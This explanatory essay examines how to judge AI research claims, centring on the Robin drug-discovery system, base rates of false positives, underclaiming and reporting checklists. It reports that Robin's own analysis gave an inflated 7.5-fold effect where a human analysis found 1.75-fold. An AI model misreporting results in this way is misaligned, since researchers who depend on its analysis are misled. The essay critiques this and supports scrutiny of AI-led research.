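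Suppose research teams propose 1,000 new methods, of which 100 work. The teams report success for 80 of the 100 that work and, because of chance, leaked test data or a weak baseline, for 270 of the 900 that don't. Only 80 of the 350 reported successes, or 23%, are real.

Now suppose every method has to pass a blind test instead. Of the working methods, 80 still pass, but only 45 of the failures do, or 5%. Of the 125 methods that pass, 64% work. The blind test removes most of the false successes without improving any of the methods.

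The 10% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If half of all new methods worked, 73% of the reported successes would be real even without a blind test. If only one in 100 worked, fewer than 3% would be. So a surprising claim needs a stricter test than a modest one, even if both teams were equally careful. The 30% is also a guess, though McGreivy and Hakim's retests of machine-learning solvers suggest that false successes are common in at least one field.

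AI could make false positives more common by making ideas easy to produce. If a laboratory goes from ten ideas a year to a thousand, a smaller share will probably work, and each reported success will deserve less trust unless testing improves too. Mathematicians can cope because a proof checker rejects nearly all the bad ideas with almost no effort. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

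### The questions applied to Robin

"AI scientists" are systems meant to carry out several steps of research, such as proposing a hypothesis, planning an experiment and interpreting the data. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built one called Robin. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) described it in the preprint *Robin* (a preprint is a paper posted before peer review), and *Nature* published a later version in May 2026. The preprint calls Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate a novel therapeutic candidate".

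The drug is for dry age-related macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of the retina and is a leading cause of blindness. After a person gave Robin the name of the disease, its search agents reviewed 151 papers and it proposed ten mechanisms. A language model compared the proposals two at a time, and the top-ranked one was to boost phagocytosis, the process by which cells behind the retina swallow debris. After a review of about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs. FutureHouse's scientists tested the top five on a laboratory line of human retinal cells, and a research compound called Y-27632 worked. They tested ten more in a second round, and the best was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already prescribe for glaucoma.

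"Autonomously" overstates Robin's role. People did all the laboratory work and replaced the material Robin had suggested for the test with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. They also told Robin what kind of analysis to run and decided when a drug was good enough to stop. The analysis agent relied heavily on specialists' instructions. Robin did choose the mechanism, the type of test and the drugs, which is a real achievement. A year later, the claim was more modest. According to *Nature*'s press release, FutureHouse and Google DeepMind, whose similar system Co-Scientist appeared in the same issue, both stressed that a scientist would always be involved.

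The baseline is the weakest part of the evidence. The preprint compares treated cells with untreated ones, which shows that ripasudil had an effect. It also compares the AI judge with specialists, and on average 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the specialists' top ten. But agreeing with specialists doesn't show that Robin chooses better drugs than they would, just as it didn't for Watson. To show that, FutureHouse would have had to test drugs that specialists picked in the same amount of time.

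Robin could not have memorised the cell results, because they were new, but it is less clear that its idea was new. Its literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 improved phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors, and ripasudil is in the same class of drugs, ROCK inhibitors. *Rho-Kinase/ROCK as a Potential Drug Target for Vitreoretinal Diseases* (Yamaguchi, Nakao and colleagues, 2017) had already reviewed the class as a treatment for diseases at the back of the eye. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form of the disease. Robin seems to have joined known facts in a way that specialists found sensible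 but had not written down.

In the preprint, Robin's analysis showed ripasudil raising phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a person's analysis of the same experiment showed a 1.75-fold rise. Ghareeb and colleagues gave both figures, but put the human one in brackets. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in a newsletter about AI, reports that Robin's figure was 1.89-fold in the published study. The drug still appears to work on cells, and FutureHouse says it has since confirmed results in cells taken directly from human tissue. A repeat by another laboratory would be more convincing.

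Nobody in the study gave the drug to a patient with the disease, so the question about use has no answer yet.

Robin speeds up the search for an idea, which is usually a small part of the time it takes to develop a drug. But Ghareeb and colleagues make a good argument that finding new uses for old drugs is different. By their count, 22 years passed between the first relevant findings about ketamine and its use against depression, and 13 years in the case of a schizophrenia drug. If a new use for an approved drug goes unnoticed for a decade because nobody has connected two papers, the delay comes from the search for an idea. They chose these examples in hindsight, though, and many other connections between papers would presumably have led nowhere.

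The broader claims about Robin go well beyond the result. FutureHouse said in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) that the system could propose and test treatments for "any human disease". ITIF, an American think tank, wrote in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) that systems like Robin could reshape early drug discovery if governments supported them with data, infrastructure and suitable rules. Both assume that an effect on cells will carry over to patients and that other diseases have an equally convenient cell test. For ten other diseases, the FutureHouse preprint offers hypotheses but no experiments.

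*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) ranks scientific autonomy from 0, where AI is an ordinary tool, to 5, where it picks important problems and investigates them without people. Robin matches the description of level 2, in which a system handles several tasks but people repeatedly select, approve and pass on information. King says Robin's main limitations are that it lacks automated laboratory work and that its language models may make false statements. He is not a neutral judge, because he led the project behind Adam, a robot that tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s, and his definition of an AI scientist favours machines like it. But his distinction is sound, since Adam did its own experiments in a very narrow area, while Robin covers far more of medicine and depends on people to run the tests.

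The evidence supports only the claim that, in 2025, a set of AI agents could read hundreds of papers and pick an existing drug that modestly improved one function of retinal cells. That result is worth following up, but it is a long way from a treatment for blindness.

### Turning a grand plan into parts that can fail

The promise about "any human disease" can't be proven wrong as worded, because FutureHouse could always say the remaining diseases will come later. Readers can split it into claims that build on each other, each with a test, a date and a result that would count as failure. The dates and pass marks below are only examples.

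| Claim | Test | Date | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin picks better drugs than people do | For each of ten diseases, an outside laboratory tests five drugs from Robin and five from specialists, without knowing who chose which | End of 2027 | Robin's drugs work no more often than the specialists' |
| Effects on cells carry over to animals | Animal studies of every drug that worked on cells | End of 2029 | Fewer than a third work |
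| Effects carry over to patients | Phase 2 trials of about 50 drugs chosen by systems like Robin | End of 2034 | The success rate is no better than the usual 40% or so |
| Patients get treatments sooner | Time from choosing a disease to approval, compared with other repurposed drugs | End of 2038 | No time saved |

The table shows whether a plan failed and at which step. If Robin's drugs beat the specialists' on cells and then fail in patients, the system chose well but the cell tests did not predict the results in patients. If they fail on cells, there is no reason to pay for the trials. A supporter could reasonably object that some pass marks are too strict, since a system that only matched specialists would still be valuable if it cost a hundredth as much. The supporter should then add the claim about cost to the table before anyone runs the test.

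A target date alone isn't enough to check a claim about progress. King describes the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims for AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and writes that "Progress is ahead of schedule." But Nobel committees often take decades to recognise a discovery, so it's hard to know which discoveries to count. His roadmap includes better milestones for a schedule, such as having separate laboratories reproduce an AI scientist's results. If each milestone had a numerical target and a year, readers could check whether the work was ahead or behind.

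### When the verdict is out of date

Asking hard questions can also lead people to underestimate AI. In "The Dangers of Underclaiming" (2022), Samuel Bowman, a language researcher then at New York University who has since joined Anthropic, argued that many of his colleagues played down their field's successes to counter hype, and ended up making false claims about its limits. He gave the example of a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to the passages in a reading test, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. People kept citing this as a weakness of language models in general after newer models had done much better on the same test.

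Bowman thought that understating what AI can do harms more than scientific accuracy. Critics who do so will lose credibility when they warn about real harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants, and society will be less prepared if AI becomes much more powerful. Even if companies spend far more on overclaiming, exaggerating in the other direction doesn't restore the balance. A doctor who hears one false claim that AI can do everything and another that it can do nothing still doesn't know whether to use an AI program on the ward.

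Bowman's warning suggests checking, for any negative finding, which model the researchers tested and when, and whether anyone has repeated the test on a newer one. The publication date can mislead. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* appeared in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026, but the two AI scientists it examines date from 2025. Robin ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, so its unreliable data analysis is poor evidence of what a similar system could do now. Lampa says language models are weak at the programming language Zig but doesn't say which models, so a reader can't tell whether that still holds.

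Some judgments about AI claims stay valid longer than others. The 2021 finding about Epic's first sepsis model still applies to any hospital that runs that version. Objections about a weak baseline or the time a trial must take also last, because they don't depend on the model's ability.

### Reporting standards and whether people follow them

A reader can answer the seven questions only if researchers publish the necessary facts. Two sets of standards from 2024 list what researchers should report. REFORMS, by Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 colleagues from several disciplines, covers any science that uses machine learning. Its 32 questions fall into eight groups, including data quality, leakage and the limits of the findings. Authors must state which population their claim is about, share their code and data or explain why they can't, justify their baselines, and argue that each input is legitimate.

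TRIPOD+AI, by Gary Collins and colleagues, is a 27-item reporting checklist for models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health. It replaces a 2015 version called TRIPOD. Researchers must report where and when they collected the data, how they defined the illness, why they had enough patients, how they handled missing values, and how well the model worked for different groups of people. A full account of how Epic defined sepsis would have revealed the main flaw in its first model. But a company can sell a model without publishing a paper, and a study can be bad even if it is completely reported.

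Researchers have often failed to follow reporting checklists. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 medical machine learning studies from 2018 and 2019 against the original TRIPOD checklist and found that the typical study fully reported 39% of the items. Only about six studies properly described how patients entered and left the study. Pauline Heus and colleagues had earlier found a figure of 44% for prediction studies from May 2014, before TRIPOD existed. The two samples differ too much to show that reporting got worse, but they provide no evidence that the checklist improved it.

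AI conferences have had mixed results with reporting checklists. Coakley and colleagues fitted trends to the share of papers that reported each kind of detail, before and after each conference introduced its checklist. At NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, the share describing the computer hardware was rising by 0.8 percentage points a year before 2019, when authors first had to fill in a checklist that covered it, and by 11.7 points a year afterward. At AAAI, the share explaining how authors divided their data went from rising by 5 points a year to falling by 3. ICLR only invited authors to add a statement, and code sharing there stopped growing.

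Researchers may now be sharing less code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, counted papers with public code at five leading conferences and found a marked fall at all of them in 2025. They suggest that reviewers check the automatic logs of each experiment and the program that calculated the final score, which are easier to supply than the full code. Five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes to check a short scoring program and up to an hour for a longer one. The proposal would catch arithmetic mistakes and some invented numbers, but Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that it would not fully prevent leakage.

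Logs matter even more when an AI system has done the research. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah gave a language model AI-run studies, half of which had a serious flaw, and asked it to identify the flawed ones. It was right 53.7% of the time when given only the finished papers, barely better than chance, and 81.5% of the time when given the full logs of code, decisions and intermediate results. The team had planted some of the flaws, so the figures for ordinary papers could differ.
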